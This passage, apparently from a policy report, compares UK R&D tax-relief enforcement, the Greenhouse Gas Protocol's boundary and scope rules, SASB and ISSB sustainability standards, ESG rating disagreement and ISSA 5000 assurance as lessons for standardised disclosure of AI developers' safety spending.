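Since August 2023 companies have had to claim digitally, describe their R&D in more detail, and name a responsible company officer and any agent who helped. Before then, about half of claimants sent no extra information. Companies claiming for the first time or after a long gap must also notify HMRC within six months of the end of the accounting period. This makes it harder for an agent to talk them into claiming for past years.

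HMRC stopped paying most relief through agents because more than 90 percent of the claims with signs of fraud used someone else's bank account. It increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to over 500 by 2024, and checked 17 percent of claims in 2023–24, up from 10 percent a year earlier. The government also made the relief for smaller companies less generous in April 2023, which reduced the reward for a false claim. More recently, HMRC published an online tool that lets companies check whether their work qualifies before they claim, as the accountants' professional body ICAEW reported in *New HMRC tool for R&D tax relief claims* (2025).

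The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. HMRC found that their value fell most among companies reporting less than £20,000 of spending, and in the arts and hospitality, where it would not expect much R&D. Many of the missing claims were therefore probably bad. But several changes happened at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which helped most, or how many small companies gave up on valid claims.

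The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) warned that tougher enforcement should not harm genuine claims. HMRC completed 251 formal reviews of disputed decisions in 2023–24 and upheld the original decision in 214. This offers only a little reassurance, because the reviewers also work for HMRC, although separately from the officials who made the decisions.

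### Keeping a reported share honest

AI developers would probably also relabel other spending as safety research if they could gain or lose by the share they reported. The Chinese and British evidence does not show how much relabelling to expect, and it does not cover published figures with no reward attached. But a rule that a third of an AI research budget must go to safety would create a threshold much like China's.

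Chinese companies had to pass a special audit to join the programme, and the authorities kept their business partners' value-added tax invoices, which made it difficult to invent a purchase. Relabelling a real expense was easier because the invoice was genuine. An auditor checking the share of spending reported as AI safety would therefore also have to look at spending just outside the safety category, where a sudden fall might be a sign of relabelling.

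Concentrating checks on fewer companies also helps. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when companies could easily relabel other spending as research, tax relief with a threshold could stimulate real research more cheaply than a credit proportional to spending, because the authorities had fewer companies to monitor. The proportional credit did better when companies had little incentive to relabel. Larger tax cuts and lower thresholds attracted companies with stronger motives to relabel, so the size of the reward matters as well as the quality of the checks.

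HMRC needed only 500 random audits to correct its estimate for about 85,000 claims. There are just a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator would have to sample projects or computing jobs within each company rather than sampling companies.

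## The Greenhouse Gas Protocol: drawing the boundary of a company's emissions

Research statistics and tax reliefs depend on whether an activity counts as research. Emissions accounting rarely has this problem, because burning fuel releases carbon dioxide however the activity is classified. The difficulty is deciding which company should report the emissions when one company owns a plant, another operates it and a third buys its products.

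The World Resources Institute, an environmental non-profit in Washington, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association in Geneva, launched the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 1998. Companies had begun to expect climate regulation, but governments could not agree on how companies should report. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, businesses and environmental groups therefore set out to write their own rules, modeled on financial accounting standards.

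More than 30 companies in nine countries tested a draft of the Corporate Standard before the two organizations published the first edition in 2001. The second edition followed in 2004, after a two-year revision based on companies' experience with the first, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). The 2004 edition is still current, though the Protocol has since added separate documents on supply chains, electricity and land use.

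### A plant with two owners

A company using the Corporate Standard first sets its organizational boundary, meaning the businesses and operations whose emissions it will include. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) reproduces the 2004 rules, which offer three ways to do this. Under equity share, a company that owns 30 percent of an operation counts 30 percent of its emissions. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from the rest. Operational control works the same way, except that the company counts the operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

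Suppose a steelmaker and a mining company each own half of a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The mining company appoints most of the plant's board and includes the plant in its consolidated accounts, while the steelmaker holds the operating licence and runs the site. They would report the following direct emissions from the plant:

| Approach | Steelmaker (tonnes) | Mining company (tonnes) |
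|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | 100,000 | 0 |

If both companies use the same approach, their figures add up to 100,000 tonnes. But each company chooses its own approach. If the steelmaker uses financial control and the mining company uses operational control, neither reports any direct emissions from the plant. If they choose the other way round, both report 100,000 tonnes. All of these results comply with the standard, as long as each company discloses its approach and applies it consistently. The consistency rule at least stops a company from picking whichever approach gives the lowest figure for each plant.

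Letting companies choose between approaches probably made the standard easier to adopt. Many companies already reported emissions from the facilities they operated, so operational control matched their existing records. Others could start from the list of subsidiaries in their accounts. A single compulsory boundary would have made the figures more comparable, but to follow a voluntary standard, some companies would have had to collect data from sites they did not run.

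### Scopes and the repeated tonne

The Protocol divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources within the company's boundary, such as its furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heat and cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, from both suppliers and customers. It has 15 categories, including purchased goods, business travel, the use of sold products and investments.

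The same tonne of emissions can appear in several companies' accounts. When a power station burns coal to supply a factory that makes bicycle frames, the power company reports the tonne under scope 1 and the factory reports it under scope 2. A bicycle shop that buys the frames includes it in scope 3, and so does the company that mined the coal, because the emissions come from the use of its product. The repetition is deliberate, since each of these companies could help reduce the emissions. The factory could use less electricity, for instance, and the shop could choose another supplier.

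The drawback is that nobody can add up companies' totals to find how much carbon dioxide reached the atmosphere. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), a member of the group revising the standard pointed out that corporate figures are not meant to be added up into national ones. Adding up only Scope 1 emissions would avoid double counting if every company drew its boundary the same way. The OECD similarly avoids double counting by adding up only the research that organizations perform themselves.

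A company can use scope 3 to report emissions that fall outside its boundary. If the steelmaker leaves the half-owned plant out of scope 1, it can report its share of the plant's emissions under scope 3 as an investment. The Protocol's 2011 standard on scope 3 requires this, but the 2004 Corporate Standard makes scope 3 optional, so a company that follows only the older standard can omit the plant altogether.

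Separate lines like these in an AI safety disclosure would let a developer report its grants to outside researchers without mixing them with its own staff's work.

### How a voluntary standard became hard to avoid

CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, gave companies one reason to publish by asking them for environmental data on behalf of investors and large customers. According to GHG Protocol, fewer than 5,000 companies disclosed through CDP in 2014, fewer than 10,000 in 2020 and more than 22,000 in 2025. Not all of these companies published complete emissions accounts, so the numbers measure the spread of disclosure better than its quality.

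Emissions targets created further demand for the Protocol. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) assesses whether companies' targets fit international climate goals, and it has approved targets for more than 10,000 companies. A company must calculate its emissions under the Protocol before SBTi approves its target. Scope 3 also spreads reporting to suppliers, because a company that wants accurate supply-chain figures has to ask them for theirs. Even a small manufacturer with no climate-minded investors may therefore need to answer a large customer's questionnaire.

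*GHG Protocol Revision* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that 97 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, said they used the Protocol in 2023. By then governments had begun to write it into law. IFRS S2, the ISSB's climate standard, requires companies to measure emissions according to the Corporate Standard, and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting it or have proposed to. Under the European Union's reporting standards, companies must consider the Protocol's requirements.

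California went further than the federal government, whose securities regulator stopped defending its climate rule in court in 2025. The state's Senate Bill 253, enacted in 2023, applies to public and private US companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must report emissions in all three scopes in line with the Protocol. The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, set a deadline of 10 August 2026 for the first reports on scopes 1 and 2, and the law requires scope 3 reporting from 2027. Business groups have challenged the law in court. In late July 2026, GHG Protocol still described the reporting programme as under development.

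The Protocol took about two decades to move from a voluntary standard to one that governments across the world write into law. By then, investors and customers had done much to spread its use, so legislators could require a method that many large companies already knew.

### Two figures for the same electricity

The Protocol's most heated dispute concerns purchased electricity. Since 2015, companies with the relevant contracts have had to report two scope 2 figures. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where a company operates, while the market-based method uses the emissions from the electricity the company has chosen to buy. A company can make that choice by buying renewable energy certificates, each of which proves that a generator produced one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable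 electricity. Companies can buy these certificates separately from the electricity.

In a simplified example, a grid supplies 100,000 MWh a year, half from wind farms and half from coal plants that emit 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. The coal plants emit 40,000 tonnes, so the grid average is 0.4 tonnes per MWh. A company that uses 10,000 MWh has location-based emissions of 4,000 tonnes. If it buys wind certificates for all 10,000 MWh, its market-based emissions are zero.

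The coal plants still emit 40,000 tonnes. To account for all of it, the other customers have to use the "residual mix", which is the emission rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed. Here it is 40,000 tonnes divided by 90,000 MWh, or about 0.44 tonnes per MWh, so the other customers' market-based figures add up to 40,000 tonnes. However, the 2015 guidance lets companies use the grid average if no residual mix is available. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the other customers would report only 36,000 tonnes, and 4,000 tonnes would be missing from the market-based accounts.

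Certificates can reduce real emissions if the income from them leads someone to build a wind farm that would not otherwise exist. If the wind farm would have run anyway, buying its certificates resembles relabelling, because it lowers the company's reported emissions without changing the power system.

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) examined 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets. It recalculated their combined scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 without the reductions they had claimed through certificates. Emissions then no longer fell fast enough to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and only barely fast enough to match the goal of staying well below 2°C. If the trend continued, 42 percent of the scope 2 reductions the companies had committed to would not happen in the real world.

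For this last estimate, Bjørn and colleagues assumed that the certificates did not increase renewable generation, because earlier research had found such an effect unlikely. Some purchases may have increased it, but the study still gives good reason not to treat a falling market-based figure as proof of falling emissions.

### Hour-by-hour matching

The 2015 guidance says certificates should match the time of a company's electricity use "as close as possible", and companies can match them over a whole year. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed that large organizations match them hour by hour. The electricity would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the company.

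Suppose a company uses 10,000 MWh evenly through the day and night and buys certificates for 10,000 MWh of solar power. With annual matching, it reports zero emissions. If only 4,000 MWh of the solar power is generated when the company needs it, hourly matching leaves 6,000 MWh uncovered, and at a residual rate of 0.5 tonnes per MWh the company would report 3,000 tonnes. It could lower that figure by buying wind power, paying for storage or moving some of its work into daylight hours.

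Supporters argue that a company should not use surplus solar power at noon to claim that its electricity is clean at midnight. They also hope that demand for clean power at hours when it is scarce will help pay for new plants and storage. Some would go further and accept only certificates from newer clean energy projects.

Many opponents of the stricter rules say the market-based method describes what a company buys rather than what it physically uses, so it needs no link to the hour or place of consumption. They also fear the rules would make clean energy claims so difficult that companies would buy less clean energy. The Protocol tried to limit the burden by exempting most organizations, letting companies use standard consumption profiles where they lack hourly data, and protecting existing long-term contracts. Some respondents thought these concessions would reduce the benefits, while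 others still considered the rules too demanding.

The consultation closed in January 2026, and Trellis described support for hourly matching as very low. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70 percent of the 909 people and organizations that responded on this point offered little or no support, and that only 12 percent of companies were in favour. The responses are not a representative sample. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), companies made up 43.5 percent of all respondents, compared with 8.6 percent for non-profits and 4.1 percent for academia. Companies would have to pay for the new data, so their opposition is better evidence about cost than about accuracy. But non-profits and academics were also divided among themselves.

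Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and accountants, also heard concerns about cost. Most of the organizations it spoke to were still working out their positions. They generally supported the aims of the proposals but worried about the amount of data required, and many thought hourly matching might be the heaviest burden.

The tools for hourly matching are improving, though they are not ready everywhere. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (2026) reports that trading on one American marketplace for hourly certificates grew by 437 percent in a year. The marketplace opened only in October 2025, and Google took part in every monthly auction, so we can infer little from this growth about ordinary companies. Google also supported a fund that helps five large registry operators handle hourly certificates. Only one had met its technical milestones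 by the time of the report, and the other four expected to finish in early 2027.

The SBTi has chosen a milder requirement. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that major energy users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour. Readers could then see any gap between the two, whatever rule the Protocol eventually adopts for the emissions figure.

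In July 2026 the Protocol's Independent Standards Board asked its experts to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how companies can cut emissions. Several approaches might satisfy more respondents, but they could also leave readers with more scope 2 figures to compare.

### Fewer choices in the next edition

The working drafts of December 2025 would remove equity share as an option for setting the boundary. Only 2 percent of the companies that disclosed through CDP in 2023 used it, so GHG Protocol could remove it without disrupting many reports. The drafts also add more comparable reporting to the Corporate Standard's stated objectives, which in the 2004 edition mentioned consistency and transparency.

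The drafts would make financial control the recommended approach and simplify its definition. A company would have financial control over any operation it consolidated in its financial statements, under whichever accounting standard it already used. For the half-owned plant, the mining company would report all 100,000 tonnes as its own emissions, and the steelmaker would report 50,000 tonnes as an investment under scope 3. If this gave an incomplete picture of the steelmaker's emissions, the drafts recommend that it also report the 100,000 tonnes from the plant, which it operates, separately from its total.

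A company could still use operational control instead, but it would have to explain why. The drafts recommend that the explanation compare the operations that the two approaches cover. The steelmaker could therefore continue to count the plant's 100,000 tonnes under scope 1, as the mining company does. The drafts also clarify who has operational control by replacing "full authority" with the "power or practical ability" to direct policies or daily activities. When several companies share that power, the one with the most would report the emissions.

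The expert group considered making financial control compulsory, but kept the alternative partly because other programmes have different rules. IFRS S2 accepts either equity share or control, while the European standards, which are under revision, have required financial control. The options that helped the Protocol spread are now hard to remove because regulators have built their own rules around them.

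Scope 3 reporting would no longer be optional, and companies would have to report at least 95 percent of the scope 3 emissions that the Protocol requires. The expert group wanted small and medium-sized companies with no legal duty to report to cover only the three most relevant categories. For scopes 1 and 2, companies could leave out no more than 1 percent of each, although the scope 2 experts still had to review the limit for purchased energy.

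A company with scope 1 emissions of 200,000 tonnes could therefore exclude up to 2,000 tonnes. It would have to disclose and justify the exclusion, and estimate its total emissions to show that it was within the limit. It could use any estimation method, so it would not have to collect high-quality data on every small source.

Two of the eleven members of the standards board opposed the thresholds in a poll. One objection was that if a company has to estimate all its emissions, it might as well report them all. The 2004 standard had advised against a threshold for a similar reason. GHG Protocol replied that under a 100 percent rule, an auditor who found any missing source, however small, would have to conclude that the company had broken the standard. This is a good argument for a threshold, though the result depends on how honestly companies estimate what they leave out. A standard for AI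 safety effort could also let developers omit a few small projects, as long as they estimated the total first.

The December document projected a public draft in mid-2026 and the final standard by the end of 2027. In July 2026 the Protocol replaced that timetable with a plan for a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has its own widely used rules for emissions accounting. The new standard would combine the Protocol's rules on corporate boundaries, scope 2 and scope 3, and add rules for reporting the effects of climate projects and market instruments such as certificates. The Protocol now expects to consult on a full draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the standard in the fourth quarter of 2028.

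If the Protocol keeps to this schedule, the third edition will appear 24 years after the second. After that, the Protocol plans to consider revisions at least every five years. It has not yet decided whether companies will test the new draft in practice, as they did before the first edition. A test would delay publication further.

### Who writes the rules

The Protocol has had a formal governance structure only since 2024. Technical working groups develop proposals, and a secretariat employed by the two founding organizations manages the work and drafts the standards. The Independent Standards Board decides on the content, and at least two thirds of its members must approve a standard. A Steering Committee then ratifies the standard, but it checks only whether the other bodies followed the correct procedure.

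Danny Cullenward, who wrote the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's report, thinks this structure gives business too much influence and the public too little information. He classified five of the standards board's eleven members as coming from business or finance, four from research and none from environmental groups. The Steering Committee had eight members from business or finance, two from environmental groups and none from research. The board votes by secret ballot. It had been meeting since September 2024 but had published no minutes, even though its rules require them.

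Cullenward sits on the board, and in January 2026 he and a fellow member filed a formal complaint over its handling of forest carbon accounting. The Steering Committee's chair decided the complaint in April, but the two may not show the response to anyone, including the rest of the board. Cullenward is therefore well informed but also an interested party, and outsiders cannot check his side of the dispute against the official answer. They can more easily verify that no minutes have been published.

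The Protocol is more open about the work of its experts. It publishes the slides and minutes of most working group meetings, and the December drafts include the board's poll results and a summary of objections, though without names. The partnership with ISO may reduce this openness, because the rules for some joint groups do not require the groups to disclose their members. Any body that sets a standard for AI safety effort would also depend on experts from the companies it covers. Because there are so few frontier developers, each would have more influence over that body than a single company has over the Protocol.

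### Whether disclosure cut emissions

The spread of reporting does not prove that it changed what companies do. One of the better tests comes from Britain, which in 2013 required listed companies incorporated in the UK to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe that were not subject to the requirement. After the rule took effect, the British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

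The researchers took their emissions data from the EU's carbon trading system, which already required large industrial sites to report verified figures. This let them measure emissions before and after the rule, and a British company could not produce the result by choosing a convenient boundary for its annual report. The authorities already had the data for these sites, so publishing a company-wide figure where investors would see it seems to have had an effect of its own.

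This comparison cannot completely rule out other changes that affected British companies at the same time. It also covers only direct emissions from large sites, so it does not show whether disclosure reduces emissions from purchased electricity or supply chains, which companies have more freedom in calculating. AI safety effort has no equivalent of the trading system's data, so outsiders could not test a published safety share in the same way.

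## SASB and the ISSB: choosing what investors need and having it checked

A steelmaker and a bank can both use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, because nearly every company causes emissions. The usefulness of other sustainability information depends much more on the industry. Investors in a software company may want to know how often its servers fail, but investors in a fishing company would have little use for that figure. If every company had to answer every question, the reports would be long and mostly irrelevant. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit founded in San Francisco in 2011, therefore wrote a separate, short standard for each industry.

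### A short list for each industry

SASB chose each industry's topics by financial materiality. Its 77 standards contain more than 400 combinations of industry and topic, according to *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), a staff paper for the ISSB, which now maintains the standards. That is just over five topics per industry. The average industry has 13 metrics, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB® Standards*.

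In SASB's provisional standards for six technology industries, 78 percent of the metrics were quantitative, according to Accounting Today's *SASB Releases Accounting Standards for Tech & Comm*. Each SASB metric has a technical protocol that defines its terms and scope. Companies also report activity metrics, such as the number of software licences sold, so that readers can compare companies of different sizes.

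A short list saves companies work, and a company that follows it cannot quietly skip topics where it does badly. But a new risk can go unreported until someone revises the standard.

Investors helped spread the standards. In his annual letter to chief executives in 2020, Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, praised them as a clear way to report on matters from labour practices to data privacy.

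### One metric in full: customer downtime

One of the software metrics, with the code TC-SI-550a.1, concerns interruptions to cloud services. The calculation appears in IFRS Foundation's *Consumer Goods Sector*, which covers software too despite its title. A company reports three figures:

- the number of performance issues, meaning interruptions of more than 10 and up to 30 minutes
- the number of service disruptions, meaning interruptions of more than 30 minutes
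- total customer downtime, for which the company multiplies the length of each service disruption by the number of licences affected and reports the sum in licence-days

Planned maintenance counts as well, so a company cannot improve its figures by announcing an outage in advance.

Suppose a company has three interruptions in a year. One lasts 20 minutes and affects 72,000 licences, another lasts 36 minutes and affects 40,000, and the longest lasts six hours and affects 200,000. The company reports one performance issue and two service disruptions. The 36-minute disruption is 0.025 of a day, which gives 1,000 licence-days, and the six-hour disruption gives 50,000. Total downtime is therefore 51,000 licence-days, or about 37 minutes per licence if the company has 2 million licences.

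Even this careful definition leaves room for interpretation. The protocol covers downtime from both performance issues and service disruptions, but its formula mentions only service disruptions. A company that included the 20-minute interruption would report 52,000 licence-days. Licences also differ, since some companies sell them per user and others per processor core. Companies must state which kind they use, but readers still can't compare the totals directly.

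For each significant disruption, the company must also describe the length, extent and root cause, and anything it did to prevent a repeat. A disruption is significant if it is costly to correct, or if it seriously affects many customers or the company's basic operations. AI developers could similarly report the total number of safety incidents and describe the most serious ones.

The software standard also has privacy metrics, but a company that uses the standard voluntarily does not have to report every metric. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, has published an index of its answers with a dash for the number of users whose information it uses for secondary purposes. Readers cannot tell whether the dash means zero or that Fujitsu chose not to give the number.

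SASB was sometimes slow to add new topics. It began exploring online content moderation in 2020, and in June 2022 its board discussed a new topic for internet companies, with five metrics on the risks of spreading user-created content. SASB then left the proposal for its successor, the ISSB, to consider, according to SASB's *Content Governance in the Internet Media & Services Industry*. The ISSB did not decide to revise the internet standard until July 2026.

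### From several frameworks to one board

SASB was one of several organizations that asked companies for similar information. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the International Integrated Reporting Council had their own frameworks, and the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) had standards on companies' effects on the economy, the environment and people. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which international financial regulators had set up, added recommendations on climate risk. A company could respond to all of them and still not give investors figures they could compare with a rival's.

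In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board that writes international accounting standards, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). SASB had merged with the Integrated Reporting Council earlier that year. The combined organization and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board joined the foundation in 2022. The TCFD later handed its monitoring of climate disclosures to the ISSB.

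These organizations all wrote mainly for investors, which probably made it easier to combine them. GRI writes for a wider public and stayed independent. In May 2026, GRI and the ISSB agreed to work more closely to identify common disclosures, but each still has its own test for what to include.

### IFRS S1 and S2

In June 2023, the ISSB issued its first two standards, IFRS S1 on sustainability in general and IFRS S2 on climate. According to IAS Plus' *IFRS S1*, a company must cover every sustainability risk and opportunity that might reasonably change how much cash it generates or how easily and cheaply it can raise money. However, it only has to disclose the information about them that is material to investors and lenders.

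Both standards have the four-part structure mentioned at the start, which the ISSB took from the TCFD, as ICAEW's *General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* notes. A chipmaker that depends on a river for water might report which board committee oversees the water supply (governance), what a drought would do to its production and profits (strategy), how it monitors the risk of drought (risk management) and how much water it uses (metrics and targets).

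For the last part, the chipmaker could use SASB's semiconductor standard. Under it, a company reports the water it withdraws and consumes, in thousands of cubic metres, and the percentage of each in regions of high or extremely high water stress. The protocol defines these regions with a published atlas, so two chipmakers on the same river cannot classify it differently.

Companies that apply the ISSB's standards must "refer to and consider" SASB's, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Proposes Updates to Agriculture, Power Sector Sustainability Reporting Standards*. They may conclude that a SASB metric does not suit them. The IFRS Foundation has said that the ISSB intends to eventually make the industry metrics for climate mandatory, after consultation.

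The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* acknowledges that some companies lack the data or specialists to meet all these requirements. The board therefore lets companies in their first year of reporting cover only climate, publish after their financial statements, and leave out comparisons with earlier years. They may also leave out scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers.

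Another relief, which is permanent, applies to some requirements and lets a company use only the reasonable and supportable information it can obtain without "undue cost or effort". The IFRS Foundation's *Proportionality factsheet* explains that what counts as undue depends on the company's circumstances. For example, a small manufacturer would probably not have to commission its own model of flood risk, but it could not ignore a public map that shows its factory in a flood zone.

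IFRS S1 also lets companies withhold information that the law forbids them to publish. Under certain conditions, they may withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity, but not about a risk. An AI developer could therefore leave out a planned product, but would have to disclose a danger in an existing one if investors would want to know about it.

### Adoption by governments

The ISSB cannot require anyone to use its standards, so it depends on national regulators to adopt them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate markets in 130 jurisdictions, gave the standards strong early support by endorsing them in 2023. By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards on a voluntary or mandatory basis and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026).

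In June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) had counted 36 jurisdictions, including some that were still finalizing their plans, so its figure does not mean that adoption has since fallen. Any such count depends on a rule for which jurisdictions to include.

Countries adopting the standards also differ in how binding they make them, which companies they cover and when the rules start. Chile has required its listed companies to use standards based on the ISSB's since January 2026. Brazil had planned to make the ISSB standards mandatory for listed companies that same month, but in June its securities regulator gave companies the option of explaining why they don't use them. South Korea, by contrast, lowered its planned threshold from 30 trillion won in assets to 10 trillion, and will require companies at or above it to report from 2028. New Zealand has proposed replacing its own climate standard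 with a version of IFRS S2, partly because investors want to compare its companies with Australian ones, but the new version would not become mandatory until 2033.

The United States has moved away from federal climate reporting. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its 2024 climate rules, which had never taken effect because of lawsuits. It called them "overly burdensome and costly" and argued that removing them would restore a focus on materiality. The ISSB also bases its standards on financial materiality, so two bodies can agree on that test and still disagree about how much detail companies should publish. California is going ahead with its own emissions law. S&P Global now gives 10 November 2026 as the date for the first reports, three months after the original deadline.

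### AI and the technology standards

The ISSB has been updating SASB's standards since 2024. It published proposals for nine industries in July 2025 and for three more in March 2026. It also proposed smaller changes to 41 other standards to keep common topics consistent across industries. On 22 July 2026, all 12 board members agreed to revise the six technology and communications standards next (ISSB, 2026).

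The staff had recommended this partly because of the spread of AI, new rules on data, and the sector's need for energy, water and minerals. The sector made up 38 percent of the market value of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies. Investors had also asked for better disclosures from it.

As an alternative, the staff considered having the board choose a few subjects, such as AI or child labour, and revise how all 77 standards cover them. This would have covered banks and hospitals that use AI as well as the companies that build it. But the staff thought the board would struggle to get detailed comments from so many industries at once, and that the new metrics might fit some industries badly.

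The sector-by-sector approach is more manageable, but it leaves AI out of most industries' standards for now. It also depends heavily on companies that may not have to use the resulting standards. Twenty companies account for 74 percent of the sector's value in the index, and 16 of them are in the United States, which has no federal requirement to use the ISSB's standards. The board had not published any AI metrics when it made its decision, so it is too early to say whether they will cover safety.

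In October 2026 the ISSB made some tentative decisions about how companies should use SASB's standards together with its own. According to its *Enhancing the SASB Standards*, nine of its ten members agreed that the reliefs for secrets and for undue cost should apply to the SASB metrics too. This would make the metrics easier to adopt, but it would also give companies more reasons not to report some of them.

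### Europe's wider test

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) uses both of the materiality tests explained at the start. Companies must report a topic if it passes either test, an approach called double materiality. Suppose a factory legally discharges waste water that drives the fish out of a river. If the fishers cannot sue and customers don't mind, the ISSB's standards probably do not require the factory's owner to report the damage, but the European Sustainability Reporting Standards do if it is significant.

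The main argument for double materiality is that the people harmed may have no other way to find out about the harm. Investors may benefit too, because a harm that costs a company nothing today could become expensive if the law changes. Supporters of a purely financial test reply that investors already want to know about harms likely to become expensive. That is true of the harms a company foresees, but it may not foresee all of them, and some never become expensive for the company.

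The objection to double materiality is mainly practical. A company has only one group of investors, but it may affect workers, neighbours, customers and wildlife in many countries. Deciding which effects are significant takes time and judgement, and the report may be too long for any of its readers. Investors may be less likely to use it if they have to search through many pages for the few that bear on the share price.

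In February 2026 the EU kept double materiality but greatly reduced the number of companies that must apply it. The old rules covered listed companies, and large companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. EU companies now must report only if they have both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The change took effect on 18 March, and member states have a year to write it into national law.

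The EU wanted to cut the cost of reporting and to spare smaller firms the reporting demands that their large customers pass on to them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026).

Opponents of the cuts argued that investors would lose comparable data on thousands of medium-sized companies. Banks and customers that still want the information will have to ask for it separately, and some suppliers could have more work if each sends its own questionnaire. The opponents may have been at a disadvantage because the savings are easier to measure than the lost information.

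The new thresholds seem to suit manufacturing better than AI. A European developer with 900 employees and €600 million in turnover would have had to report under the old rules but is now exempt, however powerful its models are. Groups based outside the EU are judged by their EU turnover, so an American developer could still have to report.

The EU also dropped its plan for separate standards for each sector and gave companies wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. However, under the revised European standards of July 2026, companies that need an industry metric may use SASB's. The revised standards also let companies choose whether financial or operational control determines which emissions they report, which brings the European rules closer to other standards.

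### Why the ratings disagree

Many investors do not read sustainability reports but buy ratings from agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. If these agencies agreed with each other, investors might have little need for standard metrics.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six large agencies. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies usually have a correlation above 0.9. An investor could therefore consider the same company a leader or a laggard, depending on which ESG agency it used.

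The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and then separated three sources of disagreement. Scope is the choice of categories; one agency might consider lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is the choice of indicators within a category; an agency could judge labour practices by how many workers leave or by how many take the company to court. Weight is how much each category counts in the final score.

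Measurement explained 56 percent of the disagreement, scope 38 percent and weight 6 percent. So even if the agencies had agreed on which topics mattered and how much, most of the disagreement would have remained. The researchers also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, which suggests that the analysts' overall impression of the company influenced some of the scores.

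SASB's approach addresses the two larger problems by fixing the topics for each industry and specifying how to measure them. But *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A likely reason is that the agencies had more facts but no common way to interpret them.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on one set of indicators, and another organization could give the same companies quite different grades without making a mistake. If ESG ratings are a guide, the organizations would make more progress by agreeing on how to measure each topic than by arguing over how much weight to give it.

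### What an assurance practitioner does

A common metric is useful only if companies calculate it correctly. In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes auditing standards used in many countries, issued ISSA 5000, a general standard for checking sustainability information. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Accountants and other practitioners can use it with any suitable reporting framework.

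ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance. In either case, the practitioner has to learn how the company produces its information, consider where material errors are likely, and look for them.

To give limited assurance on the software company's figure of 51,000 licence-days of downtime, the practitioner might ask the engineers how they record outages, recalculate the figure from the company's own summary, and compare it with the previous year's total. If news outlets had reported a long outage that was missing from the summary, the practitioner would have to investigate further.

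For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would consider each way the figure could be wrong, such as missing outages or inaccurate licence counts. The practitioner might test whether the monitoring system detects interruptions reliably and trace a sample of them to the published total. The sample should come from the server logs, because a sample of reported outages would miss any that the company left out. Interruptions that the company recorded as lasting 29 minutes would also merit a close look, since only those longer than 30 minutes count towards the downtime figure.

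A company has a reason to omit outages, but with an AI safety share it has a reason to include extra projects. To check that share, the practitioner should therefore sample in the opposite direction, starting from the published total.

The EU requires only limited assurance. The original directive provided for a possible later move to reasonable assurance, but the 2026 changes removed that option, as Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* notes. The European Commission must adopt a standard for limited assurance by 1 July 2027, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). Until then, practitioners can follow guidelines that Europe's audit regulators published in September 2024.

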